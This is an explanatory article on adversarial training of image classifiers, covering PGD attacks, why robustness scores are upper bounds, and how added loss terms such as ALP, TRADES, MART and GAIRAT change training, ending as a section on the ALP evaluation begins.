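# Testing added loss terms in adversarial training against strong attacks

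## What does adversarial training optimise, and what does a robustness score measure?

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool. At each training step, an attack alters the input in a way likely to make the network misclassify it, and the network then learns from the altered input with the correct label. The weakness this addresses came to light around 2013. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace its discovery to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks by adding a malicious perturbation to the input at test time. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found that deep image classifiers fail on altered pictures that look unchanged to a person, which they named adversarial examples.

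Many later papers keep the basic recipe, add a term to the loss, and report a higher robustness score. Whether the gain is real depends on what the recipe minimises and what the score measures. Both are approximations of quantities that cannot be computed exactly in practice.

### What the attacker may do

Suppose a network correctly classifies a colour photograph of a horse, 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel is stored as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, so the image has 3,072 numbers. An attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees a horse in the altered picture. If some combination of these changes makes the network classify it as a dog, the picture is an adversarial example. Networks usually take pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so papers write the limit as 8/255. The size of the largest change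 to any single value is the L-infinity norm of the perturbation $\delta$, so the limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$.

This rule is one part of a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). The capability is the limit of 8/255. The usual assumption about knowledge is white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture, the weights and everything else about the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that security should not rest on keeping the method secret. Without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either hard to test or trivially false, since an attacker with no limit could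 erase the horse from the image.

The L-infinity limit describes real attackers poorly, as Carlini and colleagues concede. They defend it as precise, and argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too. However, a model that withstands attacks within the limit may still fail under those threats.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move first:

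$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify a typical input.

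The loss $L$ is nearly always cross-entropy. The network outputs one real number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

With three classes and logits (4, 2, 1), the first class being correct, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. Multiplying every logit by a constant does change something, as Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out. With logits (40, 20, 10) the network makes the same prediction, but the loss drops to about two billionths. The gradient of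 the loss with respect to the input is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i,$$

and this too shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. The decision boundary has not moved at all, yet an attack that climbs this loss has almost no slope to climb.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a realistic network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack goes uphill on the loss. Each step computes

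$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. For training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, counted on the 0–255 scale.

Follow the single pixel value of 120 through this. The attack begins at a random point inside the allowed region, say with this value at 125. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 values. Suppose the derivative for this one is 0.003. The attack discards the size, keeps the plus sign and adds 2, which gives 127. If the next derivative is also positive, the value goes to 129, which is outside the permitted range, and the projection clips it back to 128. All the other values move at the same time, each by its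 own sign. (A further clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.)

Discarding the size of the derivative suits the limit, which applies to each pixel value separately. In a linear approximation, the fastest way to raise the loss is therefore to move every value by the full amount, however small its individual effect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define the step as the direction of steepest ascent under the chosen norm.

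The random start matters because the loss surface has many local peaks, and where an attack ends depends on where it began. At test time an evaluator can also use restarts, running the whole attack again from new random points and counting the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarts during training, since each image gets a new starting point every epoch anyway.

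The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single full-size step. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation limit is large, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and shows no robustness against PGD. The quality of the inner attack therefore matters a good deal. To test how good PGD is, they ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, for both normally trained and PGD-trained networks. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiment is decent evidence for the networks they tested, but it doesn't cover networks trained with a different loss, which can produce a differently shaped loss surface.

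In the outer minimisation, the trainer updates the weights using the gradient at the attacked image, treating that image as fixed even though it would change if the weights did. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

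The full method, PGD-AT, attacks every image in the batch with PGD, computes cross-entropy on the attacked images, takes one gradient step on the weights, and repeats. Brau and colleagues note that because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, training minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. A falling training loss can therefore mean either that the network has become more robust or that PGD has become worse at finding the worst perturbation.

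### Adding a term

An extension of PGD-AT usually has the form

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{AT}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{AT}}$ is the baseline loss, $R$ is some further quantity computed from the network (the size of its logits, for instance), and the coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much $R$ counts. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives back the baseline. PGD-AT still fills that role: *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems do machine-learning research, supplies it as a baseline in its task on L-infinity adversarial training.

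Weights that exactly minimise $L_{\text{AT}}$ already give the lowest value the network can reach, so an extra term can only pull the weights away from that minimum. If the extended model still scores better on test images, the improvement must come from something other than a lower minimum of $L_{\text{AT}}$. The term may help the network generalise from training images to test images, make the optimisation easier, or compensate for a weak inner attack. It may instead interfere with the attack that produces the score.

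### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines true robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is infeasible. With 17 permitted whole-number values for each of its 3,072 numbers, the horse image has up to $17^{3072}$ variants, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Croce and colleagues cite proofs that computing true robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

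Random sampling is also inadequate. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore use attacks, which search for failures deliberately. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been poor, but the score counts it as safe either way. The measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than the true one.

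The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the bound coming down as the attack improves. The weights are the same in every row:

| Attack on the network (limit 8/255) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Around the end of 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard listed this paper's model at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is stronger than PGD. The listed clean accuracy is 87.14%, so the weights may not be exactly those used for the table. The 20-step PGD score was a fairly tight bound for this model.

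A robustness score is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 16 and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images. Under PGD with 10 steps, a model trained on noisy images with an added penalty on its logits scored 27.0%, while an adversarially trained model scored 16.0%. With 400 larger steps, the scores fell to 7.0% and 7.6%. Adding 100 restarts lowered them to 1.7% and 6.7%. This reversal matters more for comparing loss terms than the looseness of any single score does. The difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference in true robustness, so a model trained with a new term can lead by eleven points under one attack and still be less robust.

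### Certificates, and why most comparisons do without them

A certificate proves that no adversarial example exists within some radius of an image. One kind uses the Lipschitz constant of the network, a number $K$ such that changing every pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ changes no logit by more than $K\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the top logit falls by $K\varepsilon$ and its nearest rival rises by the same amount, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them exceeds $2K\varepsilon$. For a network with $K=1$ and a limit of 8/255, a gap of more than 16/255 is enough to certify the prediction. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified is the certified accuracy. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the score under attack is an upper bound.

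For an ordinary network, the proof is usually too weak to be useful. The easy way to get $K$ is to multiply the constants of the layers, but Brau and colleagues explain that this typically overestimates $K$ badly, which makes the certified radius tiny. Exact verification avoids the overestimate but is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, the common type. Useful certificates generally need a network built or trained for the purpose, and Mosbach and colleagues observe that such training may interfere with the defence being evaluated. Someone testing whether a new loss term helps PGD-AT therefore can't easily retrain the model for certification without changing what is being tested. Croce and colleagues chose attacks for their benchmark because the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter than the available lower bounds.

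### CIFAR-10 and the price in clean accuracy

Most of the comparisons use CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and 10,000 test images, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Papers from 2026 still use this setup. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD with 20 and 100 steps. On 10,000 images, the sampling error of a score near 50% is about half a percentage point, so a reported gain of 0.4 points would be smaller than this error.

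Robustness scores at different perturbation limits are not comparable. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), training on ten-step PGD gives 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

Making a network robust also lowers its clean accuracy. The network that reached 87.3% in the table above reached 95.2% when Mądry and colleagues trained it normally. But normal training gives essentially no robustness. RobustBench listed a normally trained network at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. On average, their clean accuracy was 7.59 points below that of a normally trained network of the same or a closely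 related architecture. The most robust model in the set had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk for the best models but not disappeared.

Mądry and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why robust training lowers clean accuracy. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the data points, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. Their smallest networks could not learn such a boundary and, under PGD training, ended up predicting the same class for every image. No perturbation changes the prediction of such a network, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% with or without an attack. An added loss term that favours stable predictions pushes a network some way towards this behaviour, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes harder. Reporting robust accuracy without clean accuracy therefore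 leaves out the clean accuracy lost by adding the term.

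## How are extra loss terms combined with the adversarial training objective?

Few published losses have the simple form $L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda R$, and setting the coefficient of the extra term to zero often does not recover PGD-AT. Without its extra term, TRADES is ordinary training on clean images, and adversarial logit pairing is training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Comparing either method with PGD-AT therefore tests both the extra term and a change in the base loss.

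The formula for $R$ also leaves four choices in the method unspecified: which loss the attack maximizes when it generates the training perturbation, whether the network also trains on clean images, which parts of the formula pass gradients back to the weights, and what value the coefficient takes. These choices matter about as much as the formula does.

One example illustrates most of the losses below. A classifier has three classes, and class 1 is correct. Its probabilities are $p = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05)$ on the clean image and $q = (0.50, 0.40, 0.10)$ on the attacked image, so its prediction is still correct but much less confident. PGD-AT uses only the attacked image, so its loss is $-\ln 0.50 \approx 0.69$.

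### Logit pairing

Nothing in the PGD-AT loss reflects the fact that the attacked horse is nearly the same picture as the original horse, and not just another horse. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, add a term for this. With $z(x)$ for the logits, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimises

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

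over a batch of $m$ clean images $x_i$ and their attacked versions $\tilde{x}_i$. The baseline loss $J$ is cross-entropy on both sets of images, which Kannan and colleagues preferred to PGD-AT because it helps to keep clean accuracy up. The training attack is PGD on cross-entropy. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they used targeted attacks. They set $\lambda$ to 1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.5 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and reported that the exact value mattered little within a range around these.

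The ALP penalty compares logits, which can change without changing the probabilities. If the logits are the natural logarithms of the example's probabilities, which is the simplest choice, the clean and attacked logits differ by 0.47, −0.98 and −0.69, and the squared differences add up to 1.66. Adding 1 to all three attacked logits raises the penalty to about 7.1 but leaves the attacked probabilities, the prediction and any divergence between $p$ and $q$ unchanged. Subtracting 0.4 instead lowers the penalty to 1.18, also without changing the probabilities. The optimiser can therefore reduce this penalty partly through changes that don't affect classification.

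Kannan and colleagues also tried two related methods that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of clean images, usually from different classes. They meant it as a control for the effect of the pairing penalty itself, but adopted it as a method after it did unexpectedly well. They suspected that it worked by making the logits smaller, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the logits directly.

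### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the robust error into two parts. Some images the network already misclassifies when clean (the natural error). Others it classifies correctly, but they lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation can carry them across (the boundary error). The two parts add up exactly to the robust error. Since neither count is differentiable, TRADES replaces each with a smooth stand-in:

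$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the allowed perturbations of $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. In the example it is

$$0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.50}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.40}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0.194$$

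With $\beta = 6$, the TRADES loss is $0.223 + 6 \times 0.194 \approx 1.39$, and more than four fifths of it comes from the divergence.

Notation varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ where most later papers write $\beta$, so in their paper a large $\lambda$ means a weak term. The order of the two predictions also varies. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the attacked prediction first, which gives 0.227 in the example instead of 0.194. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, so two implementations with "TRADES, $\beta = 6$" in their settings may minimise different functions.

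TRADES differs from ALP in how it makes the training perturbation. The ALP attack raises the cross-entropy against the correct label, while the TRADES attack raises the divergence from the clean prediction, without using the label. At the clean image this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and an attack that starts there has no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Because the divergence term needs no labels, it also works on unlabelled images.

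Gradients flow through both predictions, and the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the logits could move freely. The clean cross-entropy pushes the clean logit of class 1 up with a force of 0.20, which is $1 - p_1$. The divergence shrinks if the attacked prediction moves towards the clean one, but it also shrinks if the clean prediction moves towards the attacked one. With $\beta = 6$, this second effect pushes the same logit down with a force of 1.32. For this image, then, TRADES makes the network less sure of a correct answer on clean data. With $\beta = 1$ the two forces roughly cancel. (In a real network the two sets of logits share all their weights, so the actual movement is a mixture.)

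An implementation could avoid the downward push by treating the clean prediction as a fixed target, so that only the attacked prediction can change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* does something similar for unlabelled images, taking the reference prediction from a separate network that has already finished normal training.

### Weighting the examples

TRADES applies the same $\beta$ to every image. MART, the method of Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, starts from the observation that an adversarial example makes sense only for an image that the network gets right in the first place. During training the network gets many clean images wrong, and PGD-AT attacks them just like the others. MART treats them differently through a weight on the divergence:

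$$\underbrace{-\ln q_y-\ln\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k\big)}_{\text{boosted cross-entropy}}\;+\;\lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The boosted cross-entropy is the usual loss on the attacked image plus a second logarithm that penalizes the probability of the strongest wrong class. In the example it is $0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204$. The divergence is weighted by $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$, so with $\lambda = 6$ it adds $6 \times 0.20 \times 0.194 \approx 0.23$, for a total MART loss of about 1.44. The TRADES loss is close to this, at 1.39, but the divergence contributes 1.17 of it, compared with 0.23 in MART, even though both coefficients are 6.

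The training attack maximizes ordinary cross-entropy. MART has no separate classification loss on clean images, but its weight can act as a substitute if the implementation lets gradients flow through it. Raising $p_y$ then lowers the weight and therefore the loss, so training pushes up the clean logit of class 1 with a gradient of magnitude about 0.19, compared with 0.20 from clean cross-entropy. This push disappears if the implementation treats the weight as a constant, and the printed formula doesn't show which version is used.

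MART's weighting may emphasise the wrong examples. Suppose the model confidently misclassifies a clean example, with probabilities (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). The weight would be 0.90, so the divergence would pull strongly towards agreement with a prediction that favours the wrong class. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) argues that this kind of alignment between misclassified examples is unnecessary or even harmful. However, MART's boosted cross-entropy also pulls the attacked prediction towards the correct label, and which pull is stronger depends on $\lambda$. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, instead regularise most where the data are most vulnerable to attack.

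GAIRAT adds no term at all. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the PGD-AT loss and multiplies each image's share by a weight $\omega$:

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of PGD steps and $\kappa$ is the number of steps the attack needed before the network misclassified the image, a rough measure of the image's distance to the decision boundary. The paper argues that networks lack the capacity to fit the surroundings of every training image, so training should use that capacity on images near the boundary. It also rejects the size of the loss as a guide, because a network trained on loss-maximising images learns to avoid large losses, which makes the loss less useful for identifying the important images.

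In this formula $\lambda$ shifts the weighting curve, and the method becomes PGD-AT as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Some of the paper's experiments use $\lambda = -1$ with $K = 10$. An image that is first misclassified after three steps then has a weight of 0.88, one first misclassified after five has 0.12, and one still classified correctly after all ten has about six millionths. The image in the running example belongs to the last group if no intermediate step fooled the network. Its loss is about 1.4 under TRADES and MART, but GAIRAT gives it almost no weight. Since $\kappa$ is a count, no gradient flows through it. The count means little while the classifier is still poor, so training begins with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1.

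### Penalties on the shape of the loss

Another family of added terms acts on the cross-entropy loss $\ell(x)$ as a function of the image $x$. If $\ell$ were linear throughout the allowed region, a single gradient step would find the worst perturbation, and the gradient alone would determine how much the loss increases. Curvature can make the loss rise further than the gradient at the clean image indicates.

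CURE, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, penalises the curvature in one direction:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

The unit vector $z$ points along the sign of the gradient, which is the direction of an FGSM step, and $h$ is a small step size. Where the loss is linear, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. CURE replaces adversarial training, because it computes a second gradient at a nearby point instead of generating attacked images.

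Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, searches the whole allowed region for the place where the straight-line prediction is worst:

$$g(\delta)=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|,\qquad \delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta} g(\delta)$$

$$\text{loss}=\ell(x)+\lambda\,g(\delta^{*})+\mu\,\big|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

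Its training attack therefore maximizes $g$ rather than cross-entropy or a divergence. In the running example, the loss rises by 0.47, from 0.22 on the clean image to 0.69 on the attacked one. If the slope at the clean image predicted 0.30 of that rise, $g$ would be the remaining 0.17 at this perturbation. The third term is necessary because a perfectly linear loss can still be steep. Together, the two penalties bound the rise in loss at $\delta^{*}$ by the triangle inequality.

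Both methods include the gradient with respect to the image in the training loss. Updating the weights therefore requires differentiating that gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary backward pass.

### Margin and feature terms

Margin methods try to increase the distance $R$ from an image to the nearest decision boundary. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, take apart two of them, which share the form of cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times a margin loss. The simpler one, by Elsayed and colleagues, charges each image $\max(0, \gamma - R)$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest acceptable margin, and estimates $R$ without any attack:

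$$R\approx\frac{z_y-z_{k}}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_{k}\|_1}$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class over a rival class $k$, and the denominator measures how fast an L-infinity perturbation can reduce that lead. In the running example, the clean lead over class 2 is $\ln(0.80/0.15) \approx 1.67$. If the denominator were 80, the margin would be about 0.021, or 5.3/255. With $\gamma$ set to 8/255, the image's penalty would be about 0.010.

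Elsayed and colleagues treat the margin's denominator as a constant during backpropagation to avoid differentiating twice. Doubling all the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the margin doesn't change. But because the gradient is computed only through the numerator, it favours larger logits as if they increased the margin. They also apply the same loss to hidden layers, where it measures distance in terms of the network's internal features instead of pixels.

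The second method, DyART, by Xu and colleagues, measures the margin $R$ by running FAB, an attack that searches for the closest point on the boundary. Its loss term is $\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$ when $R$ is below $\gamma$ and zero otherwise. Xu and colleagues chose the exponential to give the smallest margins the most weight, because moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another. DyART leaves out misclassified images, so it too needs a burn-in. It uses a closed-form gradient of the margin instead of the constant-denominator shortcut.

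In 2025, Brooks and colleagues built hybrids by moving parts of DyART into the simpler Elsayed loss one at a time. Their version of the Elsayed loss considers only the strongest wrong class, which saves a good deal of computation. One hybrid adds only a burn-in on ordinary cross-entropy. The hybrids isolate a choice that the original methods combined with several others.

### Consistency across augmentations

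Training pipelines usually alter each image at random before use, for instance by cropping or mirroring it. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, take two random alterations $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the same image, attack each separately, and penalise disagreement between the two attacked predictions:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}L_{\text{AT}}\big(T_i(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat q_1\,\|\,\hat q_2\big)$$

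JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint. Unlike KL, it doesn't depend on the order of the predictions. The hats mean that the logits are divided by a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the fairly low-confidence predictions of adversarially trained networks.

Suppose the network assigns the two attacked copies probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), with the correct class first. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both, since it depends only on the probability of the correct class. But the JS term is about 0.19 (0.10 without the temperature), because the attacks have pushed the copies towards different wrong classes. Tack and colleagues found that attacks tend to push an image towards the class that the network already confuses with the clean image. They conclude that the direction of the attack contains information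 about the image beyond its label, which two views of one image ought to share.

The underlying training method's attack is run once for each copy, and gradients flow through both attacked predictions. Tack and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in nearly every case and 2 for a larger network with TRADES or MART. Their method also uses AutoAugment, a richer set of alterations than the usual crops and flips, so a baseline with only the usual ones would differ in both its loss and its augmentation.

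### The design choices side by side

| Method | What the training attack maximises | Classification loss on clean images? | Where gradients flow | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Cross-entropy | No | Attacked prediction | None |
| ALP | Cross-entropy | Yes | Clean and attacked logits | 1 (MNIST), 0.5 (SVHN) |
| TRADES | Divergence from the clean prediction | Yes | Both predictions | $\beta$ = 1 or 6 |
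| MART | Cross-entropy | No | Both predictions, perhaps the weight | One, scaled by $1-p_y$ |
| GAIRAT | Cross-entropy | No | Attacked prediction | $\lambda$ shifts the weights |
| CURE | No attack | Yes | Gradients at two nearby points | One |
| LLR | Departure from a straight line | Yes | Losses and the clean gradient | Two |
| Elsayed margin | No attack | Yes | Logit lead only | $\lambda$ and the margin $\gamma$ |
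| DyART | Search for the nearest boundary point | Yes | Margin, in closed form | $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ |
| Consistency | The base method's loss, twice | As in the base method | Both attacked predictions | 1 or 2 |

An added loss term can influence the classifier solely through the attacks used to train it. In *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a second network chooses the attack's step size, number of steps and perturbation limit for each image. Two extra terms, used to train only this second network, score its choices by how well the classifier would perform after one update, on newly attacked images and on clean ones. The classifier still minimises plain cross-entropy on attacked images.

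### Why a new term is never a pure addition

Most papers describe a new loss term by its purpose, such as smoothing the loss surface or pairing predictions. The term also changes several things that papers don't list as part of the method.

An added loss term can change the size of the training steps. In the running example, PGD-AT pushes the attacked logit of class 1 up with a force of $1 - q_1 = 0.50$. The TRADES divergence pushes the same logit with a force of $p_1 - q_1 = 0.30$, times $\beta$. With $\beta = 6$, this is 1.80, or 3.6 times the force from PGD-AT at the same nominal learning rate. In the simplest case, where the new gradient is parallel to the old one and equally long, a coefficient of $\lambda$ multiplies the effective learning rate by $1+\lambda$ under stochastic gradient descent. It also weakens weight decay (the constant pull of all weights towards zero) relative to the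 loss. A learning rate that suited the baseline may then be wrong for the extension, or the extension may happen to compensate for a learning rate that was too low. Optimisers that rescale the gradient by its recent size, such as the RMSProp that Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet, remove most of the overall scaling but not the change in the gradient's direction.

GAIRAT changes the training updates in a different way. It rescales the weights in each batch to add up to 1, but if 100 of 128 images are still classified correctly after every PGD step, the update depends on the remaining 28. This effectively shrinks the batch and makes the gradient noisier. In one of the main experiments of *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, the weights also take effect after epoch 30 of 100, just when the learning rate drops by a factor of ten.

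An added loss term can also limit the size of the logits. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that cross-entropy with ordinary labels has no finite optimum, because a network flexible enough to fit every training image can always lower the loss by making its logits larger. Logit squeezing prevents this by adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$. At the optimum, the logit for the correct class equals $(1-p_y)/\lambda$ and every other logit equals $-p_k/\lambda$. For ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, solving these equations gives a probability of about 0.72 for the correct class, however easy the image is to classify.

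Terms that aim at something else can have a similar effect. Take the running example and halve every logit, clean and attacked. The predictions stay the same, but the losses change:

| Loss | Original logits | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| MART, $\lambda=6$ | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| ALP, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1.75 | 1.58 |

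Halving the logits raises the loss for PGD-AT, MART and TRADES with a small coefficient. It lowers the loss for ALP and for TRADES with $\beta = 6$, with a large drop for TRADES. The coefficient can therefore determine whether smaller logits reduce the loss, though one image can't establish what happens over a whole training run, where other images push the logits in the opposite direction. Because the gradient that an attack follows depends on the size of the logits, changing that size can affect the measured score as well as the model.

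The coefficient also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 87.0% at $\beta = 1$ and 81.7% at $\beta = 5$, while accuracy under their PGD attack rose. They measured both on the test images and chose $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 6$ for their main experiments.

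The same paper illustrates the two extremes of $\beta$ with a toy problem in which the data are points on a line between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every $\varepsilon$, the farthest an attacker may move a point. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no natural errors, but the attacker can change its answer at every point, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, but the attacker can't change its answers, so its robust error is also 50%. TRADES tends to the accurate classifier as $\beta$ goes to zero and to the constant one as $\beta$ grows without limit, so runs with different values of $\beta$ are optimizing for different classifiers.

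Combining two extensions changes both of them. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) applies its weights to the clean cross-entropy when it is combined with TRADES, on the grounds that the TRADES attack uses no labels and depends on the clean image for its signal. The weights therefore emphasise certain clean images instead of the attacked images they emphasise in GAIRAT alone, and the divergence term keeps the same $\beta$ for every image.

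## What happened when adversarial logit pairing met a stronger attack?

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds a loss term that penalises the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. In March 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported that an ImageNet classifier trained with ALP reached 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training baseline and 1.5% for the best earlier result they cited. In July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced a released ALP model's accuracy to 0.6%, mostly by running the same kind of attack for longer (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018).

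### The claim

The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and tried to make the network classify each image as a randomly chosen wrong class. Kannan and colleagues counted the defence as successful on an image if the network still gave the correct class. Targeted attacks like these are common on ImageNet because its 1,000 classes include many breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack can succeed just by changing the network's answer from one breed to another.

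The 27.9% was for Inception-v3, a standard image network. A ResNet-101 trained with ALP scored 30.2%. Clean accuracy was 72%, which Kannan and colleagues considered a small loss. They also reported that accuracy under black-box attack, where the attacker cannot see the weights, rose from 36.5% for their baseline to 47.1%.

"Adversarial Logit Pairing" was fairly careful about what its results proved. It noted that it had no certificate of robustness, that better attacks might appear, and that it used PGD because that was the strongest attack known at the time. But it ran PGD for at most ten steps.

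### From ten steps to a thousand

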